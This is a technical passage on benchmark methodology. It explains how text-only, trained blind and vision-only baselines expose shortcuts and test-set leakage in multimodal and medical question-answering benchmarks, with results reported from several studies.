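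Singla and colleagues conclude that nobody can answer these questions from the text, but their test is too narrow to show this. Because of cost, they left out the commercial models, which are the most likely to find a clue in the wording. The loss that Kim and colleagues measured in LLaVA could also have lowered the scores of the open-weight models. The scores of 1% to 9% are a good sign for the benchmark, but they come from six particular models, and others could score higher without the image.

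| Benchmark and format | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian medical exam, five options | GPT-5-mini | 79.5 | 88.0 | Felizzi and colleagues |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays), multiple choice | Mean of five models | 61 | 74 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | Asadi and colleagues |
| MedXpertQA-MM, five options | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | Asadi and colleagues |
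| Ten benchmarks cut to two options | GPT-6 Luna | 54.3 | 88.4 | Kang and colleagues |
| Ten benchmarks cut to two options | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.2 | 93.5 | Kang and colleagues |
| DocVQA (scanned documents), open-ended | Mean of five models | 12 | 89 | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Questions written from the image alone | Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 42.0 | Singla and colleagues |

The raw percentages are not comparable between rows because the chance levels differ. GPT-6 Luna's 54.3% is higher than GPT-5.1's 47.9% on MMMU-Pro, but it comes from questions with two options. After Cai and colleagues' rescaling for chance, GPT-6 Luna scores 8.6 and GPT-5.1 scores 30.5. With 960 questions, 95% of random guessers would score between about 46.8% and 53.2%, so GPT-6 Luna did only slightly better than chance. None of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested scored above 60% without images, so newer models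 don't necessarily do well without them. Many of these ten benchmarks, such as Winoground, include questions that depend on fine details of a particular image.

Medical benchmarks do worse. On the Italian exam, three of the four models scored higher with blank pictures than the 2024 human average of 74.8%. Medical questions often include a patient's history, and a model with medical knowledge can infer a likely diagnosis from the history alone. On MedXpertQA-MM, the five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested gained only about one point from the images, although GPT-5.1 gained more than 21 points in the Stanford experiment. The two groups used different models and prompts, and the limit on reply length in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment may have lowered the scores with images. A small gap is therefore weak evidence about a benchmark until someone reproduces it with other models and another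 set-up. Asadi and colleagues divide the blind score by the score with images and call the ratio the mirage score.

### Why open-ended questions give lower blind scores

Multiple-choice questions help a blind model in at least three ways. A random pick is right 20% to 50% of the time, while a random free-text answer is almost never right. The options also give the model information, since the right answer is always on the list and the model can eliminate options that don't fit the question or that look unlike the others. Finally, models refuse less often when the prompt requires them to choose an option. Ahmed and colleagues found that, without the image, models explicitly declined 43% of the free-text DocVQA questions and almost none of the multiple-choice MicroVQA questions.

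In the same experiment, at least one of the five models gave the right answer without the image on 86.2% of the yes/no questions, 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions and 17.5% of the other open-ended questions. Luck could account for the first two figures, since at least one of five random guessers would be right on 96.9% of the yes/no questions and 69.9% of the multiple-choice questions. The 17.5% is more worrying because luck explains hardly any of it.

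Format is only part of the explanation. Most of the open-ended questions in this set ask about text in documents and photographs, such as the total on an invoice, which no model could guess in any format. InfoVQA, a set of open-ended questions about infographics, is an exception. The five models answered 34% of its questions without the images, perhaps because infographics often present well-known facts. To measure the effect of format alone, a designer can ask the same questions with and without the options. The open-ended version is harder to grade because a person or another model has to judge whether a free-text answer matches the reference.

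### Leaked test items

A model can also answer a question without the image because it was trained on the question and its answer. Most benchmarks are public, and web pages that contain them end up in training data. This inflates the blind score even when the questions are well worded.

Memorising test answers also shrinks the vision-blind gap. Suppose a model would score 30% without images and 70% with them on a benchmark it has never seen, a gap of 40 points. If it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, and those questions are no easier or harder than the rest, it scores 44% and 76%. The gap falls to 32 points, which makes the benchmark look more skewed than it is.

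There is some evidence that leakage matters. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. They took this as a sign that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns, partly from leaked test items. However, the name could also help a model that had not been trained on the data, because it indicates what kind of question to expect. Felizzi and colleagues did not test for memorisation, and they say the high scores on the Italian exam could come from memorisation or from sound reasoning about the text.

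One way a designer can look for leakage is to run the blind test with a model released before the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues took this precaution when they trained a text-only model on chest X-ray questions, starting from a language model about nine months older than the benchmark. Another way is to keep some questions private and compare the blind scores on the private and public parts. If the two parts are otherwise alike, a higher score on the public part suggests leakage.

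A third way is to write new questions about the same images. Without images, the six models that Singla and colleagues tested scored 5% to 9% on the original public questions and 2% to 4% on new questions written from the image alone. The new questions were also harder, so leakage can account for at most a few points of these models' scores. Larger models can memorise more, so the comparison would have to be rerun for them.

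## Training a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions

In a blind test, a pretrained model can use only what it learned before the test. It is unlikely to know, for example, that "2" is a good guess for VSI-Bench's counting questions. It can therefore score low even if the questions follow patterns that a model would quickly learn by training on them or on others made the same way. Developers often train on similar questions, so these patterns can raise the scores they report.

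A trained blind baseline tests for such patterns directly. The designer trains a model on questions and answers without the images, then scores it on questions it was not trained on. If the benchmark has a training split, the designer can train on that and score the model on the test set. Otherwise, the designer can train on part of the test set and score the model on the rest.

### Training on a separate split

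Goyal and colleagues built a language-only baseline for VQA by removing the image input from an existing model design and training it on a VQA training split to answer from the question alone. It scored 48.21% on the original data, compared with 27.38% for always giving the most common answer. The same design with the image scored 54.40%. The question therefore added about 21 points over the constant guess, and the image added about six more.

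The two networks have the same design and learned from the same questions, so the six points are a reasonable estimate of what that design gained from the image. The strongest model that Goyal and colleagues tested had a better design and gained more, scoring 60.36%.

A baseline trained on a small training set may miss some of the skew. On the second version of VQA, the question-only network scored 41.47% after training on about as many questions as the original dataset had, and 43.01% after training on roughly twice as many.

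In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for models that answer questions about 3D scans of rooms. They fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of LEO, an existing model of this type, on the questions and answers without the scans. On SQA3D, a widely used benchmark, LEO scored 52.2% with the scans and this blind copy scored 50.6%. On ScanQA, another benchmark, the blind copy did slightly better than LEO, scoring 33.0% against 32.3%.

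SQA3D's designers had already balanced its answers, but some can still be guessed from the question alone. In an indoor scene, for example, the black rectangular object on the wall is nearly always a TV. The gap between a model and its blind copy also depends on the model. Chat-Scene, another model for 3D scans, scored 57.2% on SQA3D, and its blind copy scored 51.4%. LEO's small gap is therefore partly due to its poor use of the scans, and a designer should compare several pairs of models before attributing a small gap to the questions alone.

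### The chest X-ray model that saw no X-rays

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays. MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, scored highest of the eight multimodal models tested on 41,007 private questions, with 83.24%. Three radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%.

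Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with about three billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. They made three passes through the questions on a single Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer. On the held-out test set, the model beat all the frontier multimodal models, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the missing X-rays, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

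The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested on ReXVQA averaged 61% without the images, which suggested that the benchmark was weak. Training a much smaller model then showed that the weakness was more serious.

The human scores come from three trainees and only 200 cases, so each score is uncertain by about six points either way. The text-only model had trained on 100,000 questions from the benchmark, whereas the frontier models were tested without further training. The experiment shows that a model can get a top score from the text, but it doesn't show that the X-rays add nothing. Measuring what they add would require training a multimodal model on the same 100,000 questions with the images, as Goyal and colleagues did for VQA.

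Asadi and colleagues attribute the high score to hidden cues in the wording and patterns in the benchmark's structure, but do not identify specific ones. GPT-4o wrote the right and wrong options together, so the wrong ones may have the faults of model-written distractors. Human review did not remove the problem. Pal and colleagues had radiologists check samples for clinical quality, clear explanations, factual accuracy and agreement with the X-ray, and only one of 200 questions failed to match its image. A question can pass all four checks even if a trained model can guess its answer from the text.

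Training on a separate split reveals only the patterns that the training and test questions share. In ReXVQA, the mix of question types is nearly the same in both. For example, questions about which findings are absent make up 36.5% of the training split and 37.6% of the private test set. This method can miss patterns in the test set if a benchmark's designers collected the training questions differently, and it can't be used if they collected none.

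### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues recommend training on the test set itself, which would be cheating if a developer did it to raise a score. Here the designer does it to find out what the questions give away. Their procedure, the Test-set Stress-Test, uses a standard statistical method called cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
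2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four of the folds.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth fold.
4. Repeat with each fold held out in turn, starting each time from the original model.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a text-only model with about seven billion parameters, making one pass through the training questions for each fold. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

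The score for a single question x is its bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the right option. For a question with a numerical answer, it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer. If s₀(x) is the score of the same model before training, then for N questions:

held-out score = (1/N) × Σ s(x)

gain from training = (1/N) × Σ [s(x) − s₀(x)]

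The bias score reflects both statistical and knowledge-based shortcuts, while the gain mainly measures statistical ones. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 both before and after training. The bias score is high but the gain is zero, because the model could already answer from general knowledge. If the probability instead rises from 0.25 to 0.9, the model learned how to answer from the other questions in the benchmark.

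| Benchmark | Questions about | Gain, latest version (points) | Gain, first version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Space and distance in videos | +17.9 | +31.4 |
| CV-Bench | Number, position and distance of objects in images | +13.1 | +33.3 |
| VideoMME | General content of videos | +4.1 | +6.4 |
| MMMU | University-level subjects | −0.7 | +8.6 |

The latest version of the paper, from October 2026, replaces the figures in the first version, from November 2025, but the Brown and colleagues project website still shows the older ones. In both versions, the two benchmarks built from templates gained far more than the other two. The conclusion about MMMU changed from a moderate gain to a slight loss, although a second measure in the latest version still shows a gain of 5.4 points.

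Questions written from the same template are alike, so a model that trains on some of them learns a lot about the rest. MMMU's questions cover many university subjects, and training on a chemistry question helps little with one on art history. The MMMU set that Brown and colleagues used in a related experiment also has only 900 questions, compared with 5,130 in VSI-Bench. If they trained on the same set, each fold's model had only 720 examples.

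### What the blind test missed

The clearest example of why this training is useful is MMStar, which its designers had already filtered with a blind test. Brown and colleagues compared it with the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the VSI-Bench questions, so a designer who ran only a blind test with this model would have judged the two about equally hard to answer from text alone. Training raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

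Brown and colleagues also tested whether such gains could occur in normal development. They generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using rooms from the training splits of the three collections of scans behind the benchmark. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that accepts video, on these questions. Its score on VSI-Bench without the video rose from 25.9 to 44.7, a gain of 18.8 points. The stress test had found a similar gain of 17.9 points with a different model and no outside data.

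Fine-tuning raised the model's score with the video by about 20 points, to 57.1, but the gap between its scores with and without the video grew only from about 11 points to 12.4. The 20-point rise is therefore weak evidence of better spatial reasoning, because the model could achieve most of it without the video.

### A random forest on hand-made features

Brown and colleagues also offer a simpler diagnostic that replaces the language model with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of tests, such as whether the question is about a bed. The designer chooses the features that the trees can use, which for VSI-Bench include the object the question is about, the number of options, and how often an object was the right answer in the training folds. The procedure is otherwise the same, and it runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

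The forest can also help the designer locate a problem. On VSI-Bench questions about the size of an object, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most frequent answer. It relied almost entirely on the average size of that type of object in the training folds, which had a feature importance of 0.968 out of a total of 1. Dishwashers average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so one guess works for nearly all of them. The average is a poor guess for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. The designer can fix the shortcut by removing questions about objects of nearly constant size or by choosing more varied examples.

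On all of VSI-Bench, the forest scored 43.0, about the same as the trained language model, which scored 42.6 to 42.8 in repeated runs. Like the guesser that gives the usual answer to each type of question, the forest needs someone to think of the right features for each benchmark, while a language model does not. Feature importance also explains only how the forest answers, and a multimodal model may use other patterns.

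### Questions about the same scene

Random folds can put questions about the same scene on both sides of the split. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per video, and some are about the order in which objects first appear. If a training question shows that the clock appears before the table and the table before the lamp, a model can use that to answer a held-out question about the same video. This knowledge would not help it answer questions about a new room.

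Grouped folds solve this by keeping all questions about one scene in the same fold. With them, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of the questions about order of appearance. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 34.0, so almost half of the forest's advantage over that baseline had come from seeing other questions about the same video. The language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 points to 17.0. On CV-Bench, where the groups are images, the forest's score fell only from 56.1 to 55.7.

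Brown and colleagues advise designers to report both scores. The grouped score is closer to what a developer could achieve by training on similar questions about other scenes. The random-fold score also includes what a model could learn if some test questions had leaked into its training data. If designers can report only one, the grouped score is safer, since a random-fold score can make a benchmark look more skewed than it would be for a developer who doesn't train on the test questions.

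Cross-validation should group questions by whatever they have in common, which is not always the image. The X-ray collection behind ReXVQA has about 170,000 studies from 109,722 patients, so some patients appear more than once, and it would be better to group such data by patient.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* checked VAD-R, its own set of 300 answerable and unanswerable questions, using five-fold cross-validation grouped by image. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to identify the unanswerable questions. Accuracy was 48.22% given only the question and 47.56% given only the image, no better than a coin flip. This is a good sign, but each classifier had only about 240 training questions, which may be too few to learn subtle patterns.

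### Answers that leak into the training

The forest's features can also contain the answer by accident. Suppose a question asks whether a chair or a table is closer to the camera, and in the training folds the chair was closer 30 times and the table 10 times. A designer might add a feature that counts how often the question's correct answer was correct in the training folds. For a held-out question, this feature is 30 if the answer is "chair" and 10 if it is "table". The forest can then predict the answer from the feature, so its score doesn't measure skew in the benchmark. A safe version includes both counts for every question, whatever the answer.

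Brown and colleagues found that several of the features they had written were unsafe, and left them out of all the scores they report. As a simple check, they suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and computing the features again. Any feature that changes depends on an answer that the forest should not have.

A language model can also memorise answers when copies of a question appear in both the training and test sets. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models on questions from six medical image benchmarks and wrote each question into four different prompts. They split the questions into training and test sets before writing the prompts, so all four versions of a question stayed in the same set. They also compared the text of the questions to confirm that none appeared in both sets.

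### Learning the answer format

Training also teaches a model how to format its replies, and the resulting gain can be mistaken for learning the answers. Before training, Qwen2-7B began many of its CV-Bench replies with a word instead of an option letter, so the scoring program couldn't tell which option it had chosen. After training, it no longer did this. The gain on CV-Bench is therefore 13.1 points or about 18.4, depending on which of two rules is used to score unreadable replies. The choice of rule made little difference on VSI-Bench and VideoMME.

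A designer can avoid most of this problem by counting the valid option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Wang and colleagues scored their trained models this way. The designer should also score the model this way before training, because the gain from training is the difference between the two scores.

Chance variation in training also adds uncertainty. When Brown and colleagues repeated the test with the same settings or with different folds, the gain on CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points. The published gain of 13.1 is at the low end of that range, and a difference of a few points between two benchmarks is weak evidence when it comes from single runs.

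### Different models find different patterns

A trained blind baseline finds only the patterns that its model can learn. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the answer options alone and another on the questions and options. On 3,743 held-out questions, the options-only model scored 38.12% and the model that also saw the questions scored 53.75%, while random guessing scored 22.13%. On MedThinkVQA, one of the six benchmarks, the options-only model did better, with 57.78% against 54.72%.

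A perfect guesser can't do worse when it sees the question as well as the options, because it could ignore the question. The model that saw both must therefore have missed something that the options-only model found. It started from a different base model and had about 71,000 training examples, compared with more than 485,000 for the options-only model. Both models also received simple facts about the options, such as which was the longest. This helped on MedThinkVQA, where the right answer is the single longest of the five options in 38.5% of questions.

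Training a text-only model also does not always give a higher score than a blind test of untrained models. Wang and colleagues gave the questions and options, without the images, to 13 set-ups of open models with no special training. These averaged 53.96%, about the same as the trained model's 53.75%. With the options alone, the untrained models averaged 29.71%, more than eight points below the trained one. The two comparisons use different models and sets of questions, so the differences are approximate. The results suggest that much of the text-only score on medical questions comes from general medical knowledge, while a model has to learn the patterns in the options through training.

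Scores for individual questions depend even more on the model. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, a language model of similar size, only 59.7% of the 1,000 questions with the largest gains were the same. They also used the language model to choose 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the random forest to choose 1,000. Only 68 questions were on both lists, and about 39 would be expected by chance. A designer deciding which questions to fix should therefore run more than one diagnostic and read the flagged questions, since a question that one model can't guess may be easy for another.

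## Testing with the image but without the question

A vision-only baseline measures how many items a model answers correctly when given the image but not the question. It can detect a benchmark whose images reveal the answers, as Visual7W's do. Blind tests and trained blind baselines can't detect this problem because they withhold the image.

Agrawal and colleagues tested an image-only model on VQA. It did worse than always answering "yes" on the open-ended version and scored only 30.53% on the multiple-choice version. One photograph can prompt a question about a colour, a number or whether something is there, and the picture does not show which was asked. An image alone can be enough on benchmarks that ask a narrower range of questions or list the possible answers.

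### How an image can reveal the answer

In multiple-choice benchmarks, the right option is sometimes the only one that matches the picture. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* gives an example from SEED-Bench, a general benchmark of questions about images. The question asks which object has a green blanket on its back, and the options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building. Horses with riders fill the picture, so people chose the horse without seeing the question.

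Prominent features can also narrow down the answer when there are no answer options to choose from. If a brown sofa fills the view, "brown" is a sensible guess in a dataset that often asks about colours.

A question adds little if the dataset always asks the same thing about a given picture. In *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied systems that must find the right document from a photograph and a question. In existing benchmarks, the photograph consistently showed the document's main subject, and leading systems did about as well with the photograph alone as with both. Lee and colleagues then built a benchmark whose photographs show something related to the main subject instead, and existing systems did much worse on it.

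Datasets for training robots have a similar imbalance. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that each recorded demonstration contains many camera frames and movements but only one instruction. A model can therefore learn to act on what the camera shows and ignore the instruction.

Sometimes the image itself contains the answer. Wang and colleagues screened 13,940 medical images and found arrows, boxes or other marks on 4,970. In 65 cases, text in the image revealed the answer or came close to it. Removing the marks from 200 images lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 3.55 points and made little difference to some other models. An arrow is not always a flaw, since the question may be about what it points to.

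### Ways to remove the question

A designer who removes the question still has to decide whether to keep the answer options.

| The model receives | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|
| Options only | The right option stands out by its length, wording or plausibility |
| Image and options | The right option stands out, or it matches the picture better than the others |
| Image, options and another item's question | The same, measured with an input in the usual form |
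| Image only | Pictures of this kind tend to have this answer |

The image-and-options score is hard to interpret without the options-only score. Wang and colleagues measured both on 7,706 questions from their six medical benchmarks. The open models averaged 29.71% with the options alone, 43.84% with the image and options, 53.96% with the question and options, and 62.63% with all three. Compared with the options alone, adding the image raised the average by 14.1 points, adding the question raised it by 24.3, and adding both raised it by 32.9.

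The separate gains sum to 38.4 points, which is more than the joint gain, so the two inputs partly duplicate each other. If adding an input never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then more items can be solved with either input alone than need both, and the difference is about 5.5% of all items.

However, adding the question can lower scores. Wang and colleagues also built a 1,000-question subset by removing or repairing items with shortcuts. On this subset, models scored 28.47% with the image and options, and 26.59% when they also had the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a judge, classified 32 of 300 wrong answers as partly caused by misleading question text. Three medical experts reviewed 100 of the 300 cases and agreed with it on 92. The filtering may also have contributed to the drop, since removing questions with helpful text leaves a larger share with unhelpful text.

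Prompt wording matters here as it does in a blind test. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* tells models that the question is hidden and that they should use only the image and the options. This instruction may change a model's behaviour in the same way as the guess prompt. Swapping in another item's question keeps the prompt normal, but the new question can push the model towards an option that fits it. For example, "Which vehicle is closest?" would favour the car or the bicycle in the SEED-Bench item.

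A vision-only model trained on the dataset is a stronger test for open-ended questions, because training teaches it which answers the dataset uses. That is how an image-only model could score 28% on VQA. Without such training, a model that can't see an open-ended question will almost always score zero, so a zero isn't evidence that the benchmark is well designed. On PoVisLE, the Polish benchmark from *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, the models with reported results for this test scored 0% on open-ended items and 45% to 53% on yes/no items.

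### Asking people

People can take the same test. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, five people answered each item from the image and options, and five others answered it from the question and options. An input counted as sufficient if at least three of the five were right. Five people guessing at random would reach that majority on about 10% of four-option items and half of two-option items, so this test probably overstates how many items one input can solve.

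The researchers then tried to predict these human labels from the scores of 14 models. Each item had one of four labels: solvable from the image, from the text, from either, or only from both. Comparing the models' raw scores under each condition gave the right label for 41.5% of items on average, compared with 25% for random labelling. Their statistical method, which also estimates how much information each input holds, reached 61.3%. A vision-only baseline is therefore more reliable for judging a whole benchmark than for judging individual items.

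The result also depends on the choice of models. Models that read molecular diagrams poorly will fail without the question, so the items will appear to need both inputs even if an expert could answer them from the diagram and options.

### MMMU-Pro's "vision-only input"

The "vision-only input" setting in *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows the model the question as part of an image. Annotators displayed each question on a screen, with its options and any figures, and took a photograph or screenshot of it. The model receives no separate text but can read the question in the picture, so its score is a full-input score despite the setting's name.

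GPT-4o scored 49.7% on MMMU-Pro when the question was part of the picture and 54.0% when it was given as text. The 4.3-point difference reflects the extra difficulty of reading the question from a picture, but it doesn't measure how well a model could do without the question. To measure that, a designer would have to withhold the question in the standard version or swap it for another.

### Vision-only models in simulated houses

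Thomason and colleagues recommended withholding each input in turn. They took the code of three published projects and replaced one input at a time with zeros, which left the design and size of each network unchanged. Two of the projects, EQA and IQUAD V1, involve questions about simulated rooms. In the third, Room-to-Room, an agent must follow a route described in English through images of real homes.

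The table shows results in rooms and houses that were not in the training data. For question answering, the score is the share of correct answers. For Room-to-Room, it is the share of attempts that end close enough to the target. Every trained Room-to-Room agent also received its own previous action and a list of the available moves.

| Model | EQA | IQUAD V1 | Room-to-Room, teacher forcing | Room-to-Room, student forcing |
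|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 19.8 | 41.7 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Language-only | 48.8 | 41.7 | 22.1 | 13.9 |
| Vision-only | 44.2 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 13.3 |
| Full-input | 64.0 | 88.3 | 19.6 | 21.8 |

All figures are percentages. The simple baseline is the most common answer for EQA, chance for IQUAD V1, and a short walk in a random direction for Room-to-Room.

On EQA, the vision-only model scored more than twice as high as always giving the most common answer. Thomason and colleagues found that it relied on salient colours and basic features of the room. The question-answering model received the last five images on the correct path to the object the question asked about, so that object was probably in view. A language-only test would have shown that EQA was skewed, but not that the images were almost as informative as the questions.

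IQUAD V1 passed both tests. The vision-only model scored less than two points above chance, even with a map of every object in the room. The full-input model scored 88.3%, so the low single-modality scores were not due to the questions being too hard. The designers generated the rooms at random, which broke the link between a room's appearance and the answer.

The Room-to-Room results depend on how the agents learned. In teacher forcing, the agent always takes the correct next step during training, whatever it predicted, so it sees only the correct route. In student forcing, it follows its own predictions and learns from the step that would have put it back on the shortest path. The language-only agent did better than the full-input agent under teacher forcing (22.1% against 19.6%) but much worse under student forcing (13.9% against 21.8%).

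The houses and instructions were the same both times, so the first result is weak evidence that Room-to-Room can be solved without images. A better explanation is that teacher forcing produced a full-input agent that used images badly in unfamiliar houses. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the variety of the scenes may have made the images more distracting than helpful. When a single-modality baseline beats the full-input model, the designer should first check whether a better-trained full-input model would beat the baseline.

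In houses from the training data, the student-forced vision-only agent reached the target 30.6% of the time with no instructions, about twice as often as the simple baseline. It had probably learned where routes in those houses tend to lead. Testing on new houses removes this shortcut, just as keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold does for question answering.

The chance level also has to be chosen carefully when the question is missing. In a task that Thomason and colleagues call THOR-Nav, an agent must walk to a fridge, a bin or a microwave. In familiar rooms, the vision-only agent succeeded 35.6% of the time, compared with 2.18% for random movement. But if the three targets are equally common, an agent that always walks to the same one succeeds about 33% of the time. The vision-only agent had learned to walk to objects, but may have had no information about which one the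 question named.

### Image-only scores on 23 benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues applied the test far more widely, to pretrained models on their 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They swapped only the image, only the question, or both. A model's gain from one input is its score when only that input is correct, minus its score with both swapped, which serves as its chance level.

With the right question and a wrong image, accuracy was 26 points above chance on GQA, a benchmark of reasoning about everyday photographs, 34.94 points above on AI2D, 17.5 on ScienceQA and 11.35 on MMMU. With the right image and a wrong question, the clearest gain was on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, where accuracy was 41 points above chance. Madaan and colleagues also found gains from the image alone on SEED-Bench, MMStar, ChartQA, TextVQA, MMVP, Q-Bench and MMMU-Pro.

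Several of these benchmarks were designed to stop models from answering from the text alone. Madaan and colleagues argue that such efforts have replaced one shortcut with another. This is plausible, but they compared only finished benchmarks. Showing that repairs caused the image skew would require testing the same benchmark before and after a repair. Visual7W was skewed towards the image before most of these benchmarks existed, so the problem may be an old one that few designers measured.

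Only four of the 23 benchmarks appeared to need both inputs:

- MME, which covers a range of perception tasks
- POPE, which asks whether an object is present
- COCO, a set of questions about everyday photographs
- V*, which asks about small details in high-resolution images

For each image, MME and POPE ask yes/no questions with both answers, so a model that ignores the question will get one right and the other wrong. Even this short list of benchmarks that need both inputs may be too long, because models without the right image did well on COCO's questions about relative location, and MME's categories varied in how much they depended on each input.

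Most of these results come from a majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The models use different language models but the same combination of image encoders, so they may make the same errors, which a vote can't correct. If all three are poor at reading charts, for example, the vote will understate how much a chart reveals without its question.

Madaan and colleagues therefore compared Cambrian-1's 8B model with LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on some of the benchmarks. The broad pattern was the same, but the Qwen models scored about ten points higher than Cambrian-1 on MMBench, and their image-only scores were also much higher. Larger Cambrian-1 models also gained more from the image alone on MMBench. The best models of late 2026 therefore probably gain more from the image alone than the published results show, and they might gain on benchmarks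 where this experiment found no gain. POPE is the safest of the four, since its design limits what any model can gain from a single input.

In a preliminary experiment with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a "None of the above" option did not solve the problem. The models still tended to choose an option that matched the image when the question was irrelevant.

### A question-free test during construction

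PoVisLE's designers ran a vision-only test while they were still writing the benchmark. They gave 11 models the image and answer options of each multiple-choice item, without the question, and reviewed any item that more than about 60% of the replies got right. They then tested models on the finished test set without the questions. The table shows the scores on its 643 multiple-choice questions, where a model earns credit only if it answers correctly in every rotation of the options.

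| Model | Everything | Image and options | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.94 | 55.99 | 29.08 |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 64.07 | 51.79 | 24.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.52 | 47.74 | 23.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.28 | 53.03 | 4.35 |

Removing the question lowered these models' scores by only 8 to 15 points, while removing the image lowered them by 37 to 57. The researchers conclude that the image and options are often enough to identify the answer. They report a random baseline of 0.38%, but a model that always picks the same option based on its content would be right about a quarter of the time. Models given only the image and options scored about twice that.

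The options alone probably don't explain this. Models given the question and options but no image scored 29% or less, and models given only the options should do no better. Most of the gain must therefore come from matching the options to the image. An options-only test would show whether this is right.

The 60% threshold was also too lenient to prevent the problem, because models can still average nearly 60% without the questions if every item barely passes. A designer who wants scores near chance needs a threshold close to chance, and enough models and repeated replies to distinguish scores at that threshold from chance.

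### Images that keep the same label

Annotators' choice of images can skew true/false benchmarks. NLVR2 asks whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. A worker saw four pairs, picked two, and wrote a sentence that was true of those two and false of the others. Nearly every sentence therefore appears with both labels, so the sentence alone is useless for predicting the label. But the workers chose which pairs each sentence would be true of, and they may have favoured some pairs over others.

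Suhr and Artzi (2019), in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, checked for visual bias using photograph pairs that appear with more than one sentence. If the labels were independent, about half of the 33,866 pairs that occur twice in the training set would have the same label both times, but 62.8% did. One possible reason is that workers found it easier to pick the two most similar pairs in each group of four, and most repeated pairs appeared in the same group each time.

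Suhr and Artzi also calculated a worst case. A guesser that ignores the sentence but knows the more common label of every image pair would score 83.53% on the development set. This overstates the skew, because the same guesser would score about 79% even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. No pair appears more than twice in the set, so the guesser makes mistakes only on pairs that have both labels, where it gets one of two items wrong. Those pairs account for 2,300 of the 6,982 items, which means 1,150 mistakes.

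The 62.8% agreement gives a more useful estimate. Suppose workers label a given pair "true" with probability p each time. Two independent labels agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and guessing the more likely label is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). If all pairs are equally skewed, 62.8% agreement means that this strategy scores about 75%. If a quarter of the pairs always get the same label and the rest are equally likely to get either, it scores about 63%. An ideal image-only model would therefore score between 63% and 75% on such pairs, and a real one would score less because it has to learn each pair's tendency from the photographs.

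The models of the time made little use of this skew. Suhr and Artzi scored them on the 2,300 development items whose image pairs appear with both labels, where any model that ignores the sentence gets exactly 50%. LXMERT scored 74.0% on these items and 74.9% on the whole development set, while VisualBERT scored 66.0% and 67.4%. On one of the two test sets, neither model did worse on the balanced items. This comparison needs no extra training and can be run on any benchmark that repeats its images with different answers.

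### Edited and mismatched images

Changing pictures to create unanswerable items can leave visible traces. The simple classifiers in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, which use a vision-language model's internal representations, are an easy way to find these traces. In the image-only version, the model received each image without the question or any instructions.

The clearest traces were in TUBench's 400 questions about tables. Half of them are unanswerable because cells were blanked out, and the image-only classifier was right 99.67% of the time. A model could score almost perfectly on this subset by looking for blank cells, without reading the question or working out whether the missing number mattered.

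Even unedited images can reveal the answer. Part of MM-UPD creates unanswerable items by pairing questions with unrelated images, and the images for answerable and unanswerable items came from different mixtures of sources. The classifier scored 74.71%, compared with 50% for chance, probably because it had learned to recognise the style of each source. Drawing the images for both classes from the same sources, in the same proportions, would remove this clue.

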